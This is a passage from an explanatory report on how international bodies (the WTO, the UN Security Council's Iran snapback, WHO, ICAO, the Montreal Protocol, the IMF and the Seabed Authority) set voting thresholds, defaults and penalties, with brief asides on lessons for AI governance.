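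A panel found in November 2011 that the labels treated imported animals less favourably than American ones. The United States appealed, and in June 2012 the WTO's Appellate Body upheld that finding, although it accepted that the labels served a legitimate purpose. Under the GATT, the United States could have blocked the ruling at this point, but under WTO rules it had until May 2013 to comply.

The United States responded with more detailed labels, showing where each animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canada and Mexico challenged these too, and by May 2015 they had won before a second panel and on a second appeal. They then asked to retaliate with tariffs on about $3 billion of American trade. The United States objected, and in December arbitrators allowed $781 million for Canada and $228 million for Mexico, about a third of the request. Eleven days later Congress repealed the labelling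 rule for beef and pork. The WTO authorised the retaliation anyway, and the two countries kept that right, unused, until they were sure the trade would recover.

The reverse vote made a penalty certain, but the case still took more than six years. The threat worked partly because Canada and Mexico buy so much from the United States. Antigua won a similar right to retaliate over American restrictions on online gambling, but its market was too small for the threat to put much pressure on the United States.

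### Appeals with no judges to hear them

The Appellate Body is meant to have seven judges, three of whom hear each case. They serve four-year terms, and the WTO's rules require members to fill vacancies "as they arise". An appointment needs ordinary consensus, so one member can block it. From 2017 the United States refused to let any new selection begin. In December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, which left too few to hear an appeal, and all seven seats are now empty.

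The empty seats allow a losing state to stop a ruling by appealing it, which restores the veto it had under the GATT. Once a party appeals, the members may not consider the panel's report for adoption until the appeal is complete. With no judges to complete it, the reverse vote never takes place.

The United States used this veto in a case that China brought over American tax credits for clean energy. The Climate Litigation Database's *United States — Certain Tax Credits Under the Inflation Reduction Act* records that WTO members deferred China's request for a panel at the first meeting to consider it, in July 2024, but set up the panel in September. When the panel still had no panelists in December, China asked the Director-General, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, to choose them. She did not need a vote or American consent, and the panel was complete nine days later.

 

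The panel ruled against the United States in January 2026. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, called the ruling "absurd" (The Daily Star, *US appeals WTO ruling in dispute by China over clean energy subsidies*). The United States appealed on 24 February, and the chair then took the ruling off the agenda. On the same day, the United States blocked, for the 95th time, a proposal to start filling the vacancies on the Appellate Body (Kanth, 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

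American governments say they are responding to judges who exceeded their powers. A report by Japan's trade ministry, METI, lists five of their complaints, including that the judges missed the 90-day deadline for appeals, gave opinions on issues they did not need to decide, and treated their own past reports as precedent. The reverse vote makes this worry more serious because a losing state can no longer block a ruling it thinks legally wrong, as it could under the GATT. An Appellate Body ruling binds the loser unless the winner agrees to drop it. WTO members can correct a legal interpretation by a three-quarters majority, but they have never done so. Refusing to appoint judges was one of the few checks a single government still had.

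That explains the American tactic but does not fully justify it. The duty to fill vacancies applies even when a member dislikes the judges' work, and blocking every appointment stops sound rulings along with bad ones. Some trade lawyers have proposed appointing judges by majority vote in the WTO's General Council, but governments have been unwilling to break with consensus.

### What still works at the WTO

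On 24 November 2026, Colombia presented the proposal to fill the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, and the United States again refused. At the same meeting, the United States objected to Brazil's request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States can block the request only once, so Brazil can get its panel by asking again at the next meeting. If Brazil wins, the United States can still appeal.

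In the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026), the WTO's head of legal affairs put the number of appeals "into the void" at 25, four of them in the past year. Some other counts are higher. Many losing states choose not to appeal. In the two years to March 2026, members brought 22 new disputes, let five panel reports take effect without appeal and settled eight other cases themselves, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*.

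Some members have also agreed on a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. By March 2026 it had 61 participants, who promise to take appeals against each other to arbitrators whose decisions bind both sides. It had resolved only two appeals by then, but this number understates its value because the arrangement also discourages participants from appealing just to avoid a ruling. Its main weakness is that it covers only disputes between participants, which do not include the United States.

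In October 2026, members discussed a more general remedy, making panel reports final. The reverse vote would then work again without new judges, because the Director-General can already fill a panel. But there would be no way to correct a panel's legal mistakes.

### The snapback in resolution 2231

Under the 2015 deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its European allies wanted to be able to restore the UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new resolution. Resolution 2231, which the Security Council adopted unanimously on 20 July 2015, therefore set out in advance how the sanctions could be restored.

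Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, set out the procedure:

1. Any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" of commitments.
2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member had submitted one within ten days, the Council's president had to do so.
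3. If the Council did not adopt the draft, the provisions of six earlier resolutions applied again once the 30 days had passed.

The draft needed nine votes and no veto, like any other substantive resolution. Because it proposed sanctions relief, a single permanent member could bring the sanctions back by vetoing it, and any seven members could do the same by withholding their support. Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop the sanctions from returning.

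John Bolton, a former American ambassador to the UN, warned in 2015 that this precedent could one day defeat the American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that any similar rule would need its own substantive resolution, which each permanent member could veto. The permanent members kept their veto but agreed in advance not to use it in one case, under a resolution due to expire on 18 October 2025.

### The votes of September 2025

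Britain, France and Germany made their complaint in late August 2025, seven weeks before the resolution expired. Germany could complain because it was part of the deal, although it had no seat on the Council that year.

On 19 September the Council voted on the draft to keep the sanctions lifted. Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted in favour, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. The draft was five votes short, so it would have failed even if no member had held a veto. A week later Russia and China proposed delaying the sanctions until 18 April 2026 to allow more time for diplomacy, according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Security Council Resolution on Technical Extension of Resolution 2231* (2025). That draft also failed, with four votes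 in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

The reversed default still determined the outcome. Nine members opposed relief, the minimum needed to pass a resolution, but under the ordinary rule Russia or China could have vetoed a draft to restore the sanctions.

### The challenge to the sanctions' legality

Russia and China argue that the United States abandoned the deal in 2018 and that the three European governments broke it too, so none of them could use its procedures to restore the sanctions. Russia's representative said in March 2026 that they had "stripped themselves of the right", according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. Britain answers that the resolution requires only that a state in the deal give notice of what it believes to be a serious failure.

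The resolution's wording favours Britain because it does not require the complaining state to have kept its own promises. The three European governments also never left the deal, unlike the United States. Russia relies on a broader principle that a party should not benefit from an agreement it has broken, and no court has ruled on whether that principle applies here.

Russia and China also argue that resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that its expiry ended the Council's work on Iran's nuclear programme. This adds little to their first argument, because the paragraph that restored the old sanctions also cancelled the one that set the expiry date. If the snapback was valid, the October date no longer applied.

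### Sanctions without a working committee

Formally, all UN members must again freeze certain Iranian assets, stop arms deals with Iran and block trade in missile technology. The European Union and Britain restored their own matching measures within days. Russia and China, which have the most to offer Iran in arms and technology, deny that they have this duty.

The Council's sanctions committee has been unable to work because members have not agreed on a chair. The National reports that Russia and China also rejected all eight experts the UN's staff proposed in April 2026 for the monitoring panel. The panel therefore never had any members before its mandate lapsed after the two countries' September veto.

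France has said it will study other ways to enforce the sanctions. One possibility, according to NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026), is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one several governments formed after Russia ended the expert panel on North Korea in 2024. Such a team could publish evidence without Russian or Chinese consent, though Iran's partners would find it easier to dismiss than a UN team.

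It is too early to tell how the restored UN sanctions have affected Iran. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the wider US sanctions and of the war, which has damaged Iran's economy and nuclear sites.

### The decisions a reverse vote leaves open

A reverse vote protects only the decision it covers. The WTO's founders made almost every step in a dispute go ahead by default, but not the appointment of appeal judges. Similarly, the Security Council's members made the return of sanctions automatic, but not the choice of a chair or experts to supervise them. Members can also use the budget to weaken enforcement. In late 2019 the United States held up the WTO's 2020 budget until other members agreed to limit spending on the Appellate Body.

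Drafters could close some of these gaps with further defaults. Judges could stay in office until members agree on successors, and an expert panel could continue until the Council votes to end it. Sievers and Daws note that a few UN sanctions committees have adopted decisions automatically unless every member rejected them, and the Seabed Authority has a related rule for its experts' recommendations. But each extra default removes a check that a powerful state may want to keep, which makes the original treaty harder to agree on.

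No voting rule can make governments carry out a penalty. This matters less at the WTO, where the state that won the case retaliates by raising its own tariffs. An arms embargo depends on every possible supplier complying, so a country that rejects the decision can undermine the embargo by continuing to sell arms.

The power to start a penalty also matters more when members cannot easily stop it. In the EU, a fine that the Commission recommends for a euro country with an excessive deficit takes effect unless a qualified majority of ministers rejects it within ten days. In 2016, however, the Commission itself recommended cancelling the fines for Spain and Portugal.

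When penalties take effect unless members stop them, a false or exaggerated accusation is also harder to stop. The WTO guards against this by having a panel judge the complaint before any penalty, and in the meat case arbitrators also cut the proposed retaliation by two thirds. Resolution 2231 had no such step, so one permanent member could have made a baseless complaint and then vetoed continued sanctions relief, even if the other fourteen members wanted it.

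The United States tried to use this procedure to restore the sanctions on Iran in August 2020, two years after it had left the nuclear deal. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members answered that it was no longer a participant and could not use the procedure, and the Council's president took no further action. The thirteen could not vote to stop the sanctions, so they denied that the process had begun. Russia and China took the same approach in 2025, but far fewer members supported them.

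The 2025 complaint had better evidence behind it, since the IAEA's Board had found Iran in non-compliance that June. But resolution 2231 did not require such a finding before the 30 days could start. Requiring one would have protected Iran from a baseless complaint without giving Russia or China a veto, because the Board decides by simple majority.

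## Technical rules that bind by vote: health, aviation and the ozone treaty

Resolution 2231 and the WTO's reverse votes made it easier to penalise a particular state. International health and aviation bodies use a similar default to make rules for all their members. Experts help draft a rule, governments vote on it, and it then binds every state that does not opt out. The ozone treaty gives dissenting states less freedom, because two thirds of its parties can tighten an existing limit for every party, including those that voted against the change.

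### Three kinds of decision at the World Health Organization

The World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, makes its rules in the World Health Assembly, where each member has one vote. Under the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946), the Assembly can make recommendations, adopt regulations or adopt treaties.

| Decision | Votes needed, of those present and voting | Whom it binds | What a dissenting state can do |
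|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation (Article 23) | Simple majority | Nobody | Ignore it, but report each year on the action it took |
| Regulation (Articles 21 and 22) | Simple majority | Every member that does not reject it in time | Reject it or enter reservations before the deadline |
| Treaty (Articles 19 and 20) | Two thirds | Only members that accept it | Decline to accept it, but give reasons after 18 months |

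A treaty needs more votes than a regulation, although it binds only the states that choose to join. This seems backwards if more coercive rules should need more votes. It is partly because Article 21 limits regulations to five technical subjects, including quarantine, the naming of diseases and the safety of medicines in international trade, while a treaty can cover anything in WHO's field. A government can also opt out of a regulation by sending a letter.

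A government that does nothing is not bound by a treaty, but it is bound by a regulation once the deadline for rejecting it has passed. South Centre (2025), a research organisation of developing countries, draws this contrast between WHO's health regulations and its Pandemic Agreement, which needs ratification because members adopted it under Article 19. Opt-out rules take effect much faster because dozens of parliaments do not have to approve them first, but a country can therefore take on new duties without its parliament voting on them.

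### Emergencies declared without a vote

The International Health Regulations are WHO's main rules on the spread of disease. A government that assesses an event as a possible international emergency must notify WHO within 24 hours. If WHO hears of an outbreak from another source, the government must also answer WHO's questions within 24 hours. These duties are binding, but WHO's advice on how to respond to an emergency is not.

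Under Article 12 of the regulations, WHO's Director-General decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" after consulting the country where it is happening. If the two cannot agree within 48 hours, the Director-General seeks advice from the Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts, before making the final decision. The Director-General must consider the committee's advice, the country's information and the scientific evidence, but no state votes, and neither the country nor the committee has a veto. In July 2022 the Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over monkeypox even though nine committee members opposed it and six supported it.

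The Director-General then issues temporary recommendations, which may cover travellers, goods and the treatment of patients. They expire after three months unless the Director-General extends them. The regulations define them as "non-binding advice" (WHO, *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)*, 2024), but they can still influence governments. According to ASIL Insights (2024), a publication of the American Society of International Law, WHO's standing recommendations, which deal with longer-term risks, can serve as a benchmark for national health measures.

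Governments can let one official make the declaration because it does not oblige them to close a border or a school. A vote would also take time and let the affected country's allies bargain over the facts. But a declaration can harm that country. It allows WHO to share information that the country supplied in confidence, and other governments may react more harshly than WHO advises. When WHO declared COVID-19 an emergency on 30 January 2020, it recommended no restrictions on travel or trade. The next day the United States announced that it would bar most foreign travellers who had recently been in China. WHO's advice was not binding, so it could not prevent members from imposing restrictions or require them to act.

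### The 2024 amendments and the American rejection

Governments proposed more than 300 changes to the regulations after the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Assembly adopted a much shorter list by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency", which the Director-General also declares. It applies when a communicable disease is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and causing serious disruption, or is at high risk of doing so, and needs a coordinated international response. WHO must also work to remove barriers to fair access to medicines and vaccines in an emergency, and members must help, but only "subject to applicable law and available resources".

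WHO notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024. Most had ten months to reject them or enter reservations, and the amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. Four countries had 18 months because they had rejected a 2022 amendment that shortened the time limits. For them, the 2024 amendments would take effect a year later. The Assembly could therefore shorten the period for objecting only for states that did not reject the change.

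The United States sent its rejection on 18 July 2025, one day before the deadline. The US health department's press release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (HHS, 2025), claimed that the amended rules would let WHO "order global lockdowns". The amendments do not give it that power, because WHO's recommendations remain non-binding. *US Rejection of International Rules on Health Threats is Based on ‘Inaccuracies’* (Cullinan, 2025) reports Tedros's reply that the decision was based on errors.

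The American government had a better argument about consent. In a joint statement published by HHS, the health secretary and the secretary of state noted that the amendments would have become binding on the United States even though it was leaving WHO. If the government had missed the deadline, the country would have taken on new duties without a vote in Congress. The duties were mostly modest, such as naming a national authority to coordinate the regulations, but the objection would also apply to heavier ones.

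South Centre, which considers the American rejection misguided, says a few other countries also rejected the amendments, mainly to assert their sovereignty over health. None of these rejections delayed the amendments for anyone else. The United States could have blocked the amendments under a unanimity rule, but the opt-out rule let it exempt only itself. In health, this has a drawback, because an outbreak in an exempt country can still spread to all the others.

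### How aviation standards take effect

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) sets technical rules for international flight under the 1944 *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (the Chicago Convention). Its Council of 36 states adopts standards on matters such as pilot licences, aircraft safety and air traffic control. A technical body, the Air Navigation Commission, reviews the drafts before the Council votes.

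Article 90 requires two thirds of the Council, or 24 votes, to adopt a standard, so 13 Council members can block one. The Council then sends the adopted standard to all 193 member states. It takes effect after three months, or longer if the Council chooses, unless a majority of member states, at least 97, register their disapproval.

A state that cannot find 96 allies can still opt out of a standard alone. Under Article 38, a government that finds it impracticable to comply must notify ICAO of the differences between its practice and the standard, within 60 days if the Council has amended the standard. ICAO then informs the other members, but nobody has to approve the difference. States cannot opt out of the rules for flying over the high seas. No country's own rules govern that airspace, so Article 12 applies ICAO's rules directly.

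A state that opts out of a standard faces few legal consequences but can lose a lot of business. Article 33 obliges states to recognise each other's aircraft certificates and pilot licences only if the requirements for issuing them meet ICAO's minimum standards. A government may license pilots with less training than the standard requires, but other countries may refuse to let those pilots fly there.

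### Penalties for defying a ruling

If two members cannot settle a dispute about the Chicago Convention, Article 84 allows either to ask the Council to decide it, and no party to the dispute may vote. The losing side can appeal to the International Court of Justice or an arbitral tribunal. The convention's own penalties, in Articles 87 and 88, apply to defying a ruling, so a state that has openly notified a difference from a standard does not risk them merely by departing from it.

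If an airline does not comply with the final decision, Article 87 requires every member to close its airspace to that airline. If a state is in default, Article 88 requires the Assembly, where all members vote, to suspend that state's voting power in both the Assembly and the Council.

The Council decides disputes by a majority of its members, or 19 votes. It would therefore need fewer votes to ban an airline from the airspace of every ICAO member than to adopt a standard for runway lights, and no member could veto the ban. One justification is that a ruling applies duties that states have already accepted, while a standard adds new ones.

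The Council first decided the merits of a dispute in May 2025, so neither penalty could have applied before then. In a case brought by Australia and the Netherlands, it found Russia responsible for the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine in 2014. The ruling concerned Article 3 bis, which ICAO summarises as the "non-use of weapons against civil aircraft in flight". Russia appealed to the International Court of Justice in September 2025, which suspends the Council's decision under Article 86. If Russia lost the appeal and still refused to comply, the only penalty under Article 88 would be the loss of its votes.

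### Pressure from states that refuse flights

Governments have put much more pressure on each other by restricting flights. In 2015 ICAO auditors found serious weaknesses in how Thailand supervised its airlines. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights, and in December the US aviation regulator downgraded Thailand's safety rating, which prevented its airlines from opening new routes to the United States. ICAO supplied the evidence, and each government decided for itself how to respond, without a Council vote to punish Thailand.

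ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, after Thailand had re-examined its airlines. The United States did not restore the higher rating until April 2025. A country with a large market can therefore keep pressure on another country long after ICAO is satisfied, and it needs no vote of ICAO's members to start or continue the restriction. The restricted country could bring a dispute to the ICAO Council, but the Council has been slow to decide them.

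This kind of pressure, which AI proposals modelled on aviation would copy, works best when the restricting country has a market that foreign companies want to reach. A small country that closed its airports to American airlines would probably hurt itself more than it hurt the United States. The system also depends on regulators judging safety honestly, because a government could use a safety rating to protect its own airlines. ICAO's audits make such abuse easier to spot but do not prevent it.

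### Tightening limits under the Montreal Protocol

Letting individual countries opt out would have been riskier in the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, than in aviation. An airline has a reason to meet the standard because it could otherwise lose access to foreign airports. A chemical company has less reason to stop making a harmful product, since the damage falls on the whole world and the company may gain customers when its competitors stop.

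Under Article 2(9) of the ozone treaty, the parties can adjust the limits on producing and consuming substances the treaty already covers, starting from assessments by scientific, technical and economic experts. The secretariat must circulate any proposal at least six months before the meeting, and the parties must try to agree by consensus. If every effort fails, the treaty text published by METI allows a vote "as a last resort". The adjustment then needs two thirds of the parties present and voting, including majorities of both the developing and the developed countries that vote.

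An adjustment binds every party, including those that voted against it. It normally enters into force six months after the parties receive official notice, according to the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

The original rule required the two-thirds majority to represent at least half of the world's consumption of the controlled substances, which gave the largest users, mostly rich countries, strong power to block decisions. In 1990, when the parties wanted China and India to join, they replaced the consumption test with a requirement for majorities in the two groups, according to the amendment text published by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. The Seabed Authority also votes by group, but its groups are based on members' interests in mining.

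Suppose 120 developing and 40 developed countries vote. Two thirds of the total is 107, so under a plain two-thirds rule the developing countries could pass an adjustment alone. The group rule also requires votes from 21 developed countries, so 20 of them can block it, although they are only an eighth of those voting. The developing countries gain no extra protection here, because 54 of them can already block a proposal under the two-thirds rule, while it would take 60 to deny it a majority within their group.

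In practice the parties have adopted their adjustments by consensus, though always with a vote as the fallback.

### Adjusting a limit and creating a new duty

Adding a substance to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment under Article 2(10). Two thirds of the parties present and voting can adopt an amendment, but it binds only the states that then ratify it. At their 1999 meeting in Beijing, the parties adjusted the limits on methyl bromide, a pesticide the treaty already covered, and those changes bound all parties. They also adopted an amendment to control a new substance, bromochloromethane, but it did not enter into force until 2002, according to the United Nations.

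| | Adjustment | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| What it changes | Limits on a substance already controlled | The list of controlled substances |
| Votes needed if consensus fails | Two thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries | Two thirds |
| Whom it binds | All parties | Parties that ratify it |
| What a dissenting state can do | Leave the treaty | Decline to ratify |

The ozone treaty treats new chemicals differently from those it already covers because of consent. A country that joins the treaty knows which chemicals it covers, so it can work out which of its industries a later vote might affect. A new chemical may affect companies that had no stake in the original agreement, so each government must agree again.

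The size of the change does not matter, however. The 1987 treaty required developed countries to halve their use of the main CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1990 the parties used an adjustment to require a complete phase-out by 2000. Another adjustment, agreed in Copenhagen in 1992, brought the deadline forward to 1996 and also bound all parties, as the United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* notes. A government that had agreed to halve its use of a chemical thus had to give it up almost entirely, without a new ratification. A body that could change AI training limits could use the same distinction, but its members would need to know how far an "adjustment" could go.

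A party that cannot accept an adjustment may withdraw from the Montreal Protocol with one year's notice, once it has been subject to the controls for four years. Withdrawal restricts a country's trade because Article 4 bans parties from trading controlled substances with countries outside the treaty. Under the same article, a party that has not accepted the controls on a particular substance is treated as an outsider for that substance. A country that refuses to ratify an amendment may therefore lose access to suppliers and customers in the countries that ratified it.

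## Votes weighted by money or grouped by interest: the IMF and the Seabed Authority

In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol replaced a voting rule that favoured the largest users of ozone-damaging chemicals with one that required majorities in two groups of countries. The IMF, which lends to governments in financial trouble, still gives more votes to members that contribute more money, and the United States has enough votes to block the IMF's most severe penalty on its own. The International Seabed Authority, which licenses mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, gives each member of its Council one vote but lets a majority within certain groups defeat a decision. The United States has never joined the Authority and may soon license mining in the same waters itself.

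### How the IMF shares out votes

Each IMF member contributes a *quota*, based largely on the size of its economy. Every member has the same number of *basic votes*, plus additional votes in proportion to its quota. According to Forethought, the basic votes make up about 5 per cent of the total. Split equally among 191 members, they give each one less than 0.03 per cent of all votes.

The United States holds about 16.5 per cent of the votes in the IMF. The Bretton Woods Project's *IMF and World Bank decision making and governance* (2020) put its share at 16.52 per cent, and it has changed little since. Most substantive decisions need only a majority of the votes cast, although the same page says they need 85 per cent of the votes. The IMF's founding treaty, its Articles of Agreement, reserves the 85 per cent threshold for a limited list of decisions, including changes to quotas and the expulsion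 of a member.

All IMF members have a seat on the Board of Governors, which leaves daily business to an Executive Board of 25 directors. Most directors represent several countries and must cast all of those countries' votes the same way. Directors rarely vote formally, but they know how a vote would go, so voting shares still influence what they agree on.

### From yearly advice to expulsion

Under Article IV, IMF economists normally review each member's economy once a year. They meet officials, write a report with recommendations and send it to the Executive Board for discussion. The member must take part and supply data but can ignore the advice. If it needs a loan, however, the IMF can make similar policies a condition of lending.

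Article XXVI sets out penalties for members that fail to meet their obligations, for example by not repaying the IMF. The IMF's *The Third Amendment* shows that suspension of voting rights was added to these penalties in November 1992. Before then, the IMF had no step between cutting off a member's access to loans and expelling it.

| Step | Votes needed | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of access to IMF funds | Majority of the votes cast | Members with half of the votes cast |
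| Suspension of voting rights | 70 per cent of all votes | Members with more than 30 per cent |
| End of the suspension | 70 per cent of all votes | Members with more than 30 per cent |
| Compulsory withdrawal | A majority of the Governors, holding 85 per cent of all votes | Members with more than 15 per cent, or half of the Governors |

More severe penalties require larger majorities. If the United States opposes a penalty, the other members have at most 83.5 per cent of the votes, which is enough to suspend a country's voting rights but not to expel the country. To block a suspension, the United States would need allies with another 13.5 per cent, which is more than the combined share of Japan and China, the next largest members.

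However, the United States could veto the expulsion of an ally but not its own, the reverse of what a duty to abstain would achieve at the UN. The IMF can expel a member only after suspending its voting rights, and a suspended member's votes no longer count towards the total. The United States is still strongly protected against suspension, which requires 70 per cent of the total vote. The other members hold 83.5 per cent, so suspending the United States against its will would take about 84 per cent of their votes.

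The United States has no such veto at the World Bank, the IMF's sister organisation. Under the Bank's *IBRD Articles of Agreement*, a majority of the Governors with a majority of the votes can suspend a member. The suspended country automatically leaves the Bank after a year unless the same majority restores its membership. Both organisations weight votes by money, so the American veto over expulsion from the IMF comes from the 85 per cent threshold rather than weighting alone.

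### How the IMF has used its penalties

The IMF expelled Czechoslovakia in 1954, after its communist government refused to supply economic data. At the time, the treaty required only a majority of the Governors holding a majority of the votes, so the United States could not have blocked the decision alone. The IMF has not expelled a member since.

The IMF suspended the voting rights of Sudan in 1993, Zaire in 1994, and Liberia and Zimbabwe in 2003. All four had fallen far behind on their debts to it, and all later regained their votes. Each had well under 1 per cent of the total vote, so the suspensions removed little influence.

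Expulsion is a more serious threat because it can damage a country's relations with other lenders. The IMF began expulsion proceedings against Sudan and Zimbabwe but did not complete them. In 2005 Zimbabwe unexpectedly paid about $120 million shortly before the Executive Board was due to consider its case. The timing suggests that the threat had some effect, although Zimbabwe did not recover its voting rights until 2010.

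These penalties mainly threaten countries that borrow. A rich country breaks no rule by ignoring the IMF's advice, and if it does break a rule, it loses little when the IMF refuses it a loan it does not need.

### Who can change the shares

Developing countries have long complained that they have too few votes. *The Governance* (2024), which describes the IMF before its 2008 reforms, criticizes the decline in basic votes as a share of the total. It also objects that some variables used to set quotas had not changed in more than fifty years, so voting power had not kept up with the world economy.

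The IMF has since raised the quotas of China, Korea, Mexico and Turkey, which it identified as its most under-represented members (IMF 2008), and then agreed to increase basic votes and adopt a new quota formula. Half of the formula depends on national income, and the rest on a country's openness to trade and finance, the variability of its foreign receipts and capital flows, and its reserves. The formula only guides quota negotiations, so a country whose economy grows does not automatically gain votes.

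Any change in quotas needs 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block a change that would reduce its own share. The US Congress can also block a change by delaying approval. The Board of Governors approved a package of reforms in 2010, but it did not take effect until January 2016, a month after Congress agreed to it. The reforms left the American share above 15 per cent, which preserved the veto.

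Nordquist and Christoph (2024), in *Governance Reforms of the Bretton Woods Institutions*, describe the review of IMF quotas due in 2028 as the first chance since 2010 to change members' shares significantly. They expect members to see the result as illegitimate if large countries such as China and India do not gain votes. They report that the United States and Japan are reluctant to give China a much larger role.

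Weighting votes by contributions has a clear justification in a lending organisation, because otherwise borrowers would decide how to spend money that comes mostly from other governments. But borrowers have to live with the loan conditions, and the present rule also lets the largest contributor keep its influence after its share of the world economy has fallen.

### The Seabed Authority's groups

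The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea treats the minerals of the international seabed as "the common heritage of mankind" and gives the Authority control over mining them. The *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (full text from the Centre for International Law, 1994) rewrote much of this system.

An Assembly of all members elects a Council of 36, which approves mining plans and supervises the work. Each Council member has one vote, but most also belong to a voting group, which the agreement calls a *chamber*.

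| Seats | Who holds them | Voting group |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Large consumers or importers of the metals found on the seabed | Consumers |
| 4 | States that have invested most in seabed mining | Investors |
| 4 | Major exporters of the same metals, including at least two developing countries | Exporters |
| 6 | Developing countries with special interests, such as islands and landlocked states | Developing countries |
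| 18 | States elected to balance the world's regions | Developing countries join their group; the others have none |

The Council first tries to reach consensus. If it cannot, a decision of substance needs two thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority in any one group can block it. If all 36 members vote, 24 votes are normally enough, but three consumers, three investors or three exporters can block a decision that the other 33 members support. An even split within a group does not block a decision.

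Wolfrum (1995), in *The Decision-Making Process According to Sec. 3 of the Annex*, cites an American estimate that blocking a decision through the developing countries' group would take eleven votes. He adds that a developed country outside the groups has no comparable power and would need twelve allies to deny a decision a two-thirds majority.

### Rules that one state can block

Four matters still need consensus in the Council, so any of its 36 members can stop them:

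- measures to protect developing countries that mine on land from competition from the seabed
- rules for sharing the money from seabed mining
- the detailed rules for exploring and mining the seabed
- amendments to the treaty's seabed provisions

If a member plans to object, the Council's president must set up a conciliation committee of up to nine members. The committee has 14 days to look for a compromise. If it finds none, the proposal fails, because the treaty does not allow the Council to vote on it instead.

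The 1994 agreement tried to prevent a single objector from using this rule to delay mining indefinitely. A state whose company plans to apply to mine can ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses the deadline, it must still "consider and provisionally approve" a pending application, using the treaty's general principles and any provisional rules. Wolfrum concludes that the need for consensus cannot ultimately stop seabed mining.

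In June 2021 the Pacific island state of Nauru, which sponsored a subsidiary of the Canadian firm The Metals Company, made such a request. The deadline passed in July 2023 without a complete set of rules. The Council then declared that commercial mining should not go ahead without them, but did not decide how it would handle an application. Some governments argue that the duty to "consider" an application allows the Council to reject it, while the words "and provisionally approve" suggest that it cannot. The company has not tested the question, because it sought a permit from the United States instead.

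### Mining plans that stand unless the Council rejects them

A company or government that wants to explore or mine must submit a *plan of work* to the Legal and Technical Commission. Governments nominate the Commission's experts, and the Council elects them. The experts must not have a financial interest in seabed mining, and the treaty limits the grounds on which they can judge a plan. They decide by a simple majority of those voting.

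If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two thirds of the members voting, including a majority in every group, vote to reject it. If the Council does nothing within the set period, normally 60 days, the plan takes effect. This is a reverse vote, like those at the WTO, but the default is to approve an application rather than a penalty.

If all 36 Council members vote, two of the four investors can stop the Council from rejecting a plan, even if the other 34 members want to reject it. The treaty provides for a Commission of 15 experts, although the Council can enlarge it. With 15 members, eight experts could recommend a plan and two governments could then block its rejection.

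If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the Council can still approve it, but only under its ordinary rule, which requires a two-thirds majority with no group opposed. The Commission's decision determines whether a plan's supporters or its opponents need to gather the votes.

This system makes it harder for governments to reject a sound application for political reasons, but it also makes the experts' mistakes difficult to correct. The original 1982 rules favoured applicants even more. The Council could reject a recommended plan only by consensus, although the state behind the application had no say. The 1994 agreement lowered the threshold for rejection and dropped that exclusion. A state in the investors' group can now vote on its own company's plan, and needs only one ally in the group to prevent its rejection.

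### Ordering an emergency halt

Under Article 162 of the Convention, the Council can issue emergency orders suspending or changing mining operations to prevent serious harm to the marine environment. The Commission can recommend an order, and the Council must treat that recommendation as a priority.

Under the original text, an order needed the support of three quarters of the members voting and a majority of the whole Council. It expired after 30 days unless the Council confirmed it by consensus. The 1994 agreement cancelled the paragraph that contained these conditions. An order now needs two thirds with no group opposed, and the 30-day limit appears to have been removed too.

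Issuing an order and keeping it in force is therefore easier than it was under the 1982 rules, but stopping mining is still harder than letting it begin. Two investor states can secure approval of a mining plan that the experts have recommended. If the mining later threatens serious harm, three investor states can block an order to halt it, even if the experts have asked for one. These states are also the most likely to have companies doing the mining.

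A body whose main aim was to prevent irreversible damage could reverse these defaults. An expert recommendation to stop would take effect at once unless the Council voted to lift it, and permission to start would need a positive vote. A mistaken warning could then stop mining companies' expensive work, though a short time limit on the automatic halt could reduce that risk.

Under Article 185, the Authority's Assembly can also suspend the rights of a member state that has grossly and persistently broken the seabed rules, if the Council recommends it. The Seabed Disputes Chamber, a specialised international court, must first find that the state has done so. At the IAEA, by contrast, the governments on the Board decide whether a state has broken the rules.

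### Why the United States stayed out

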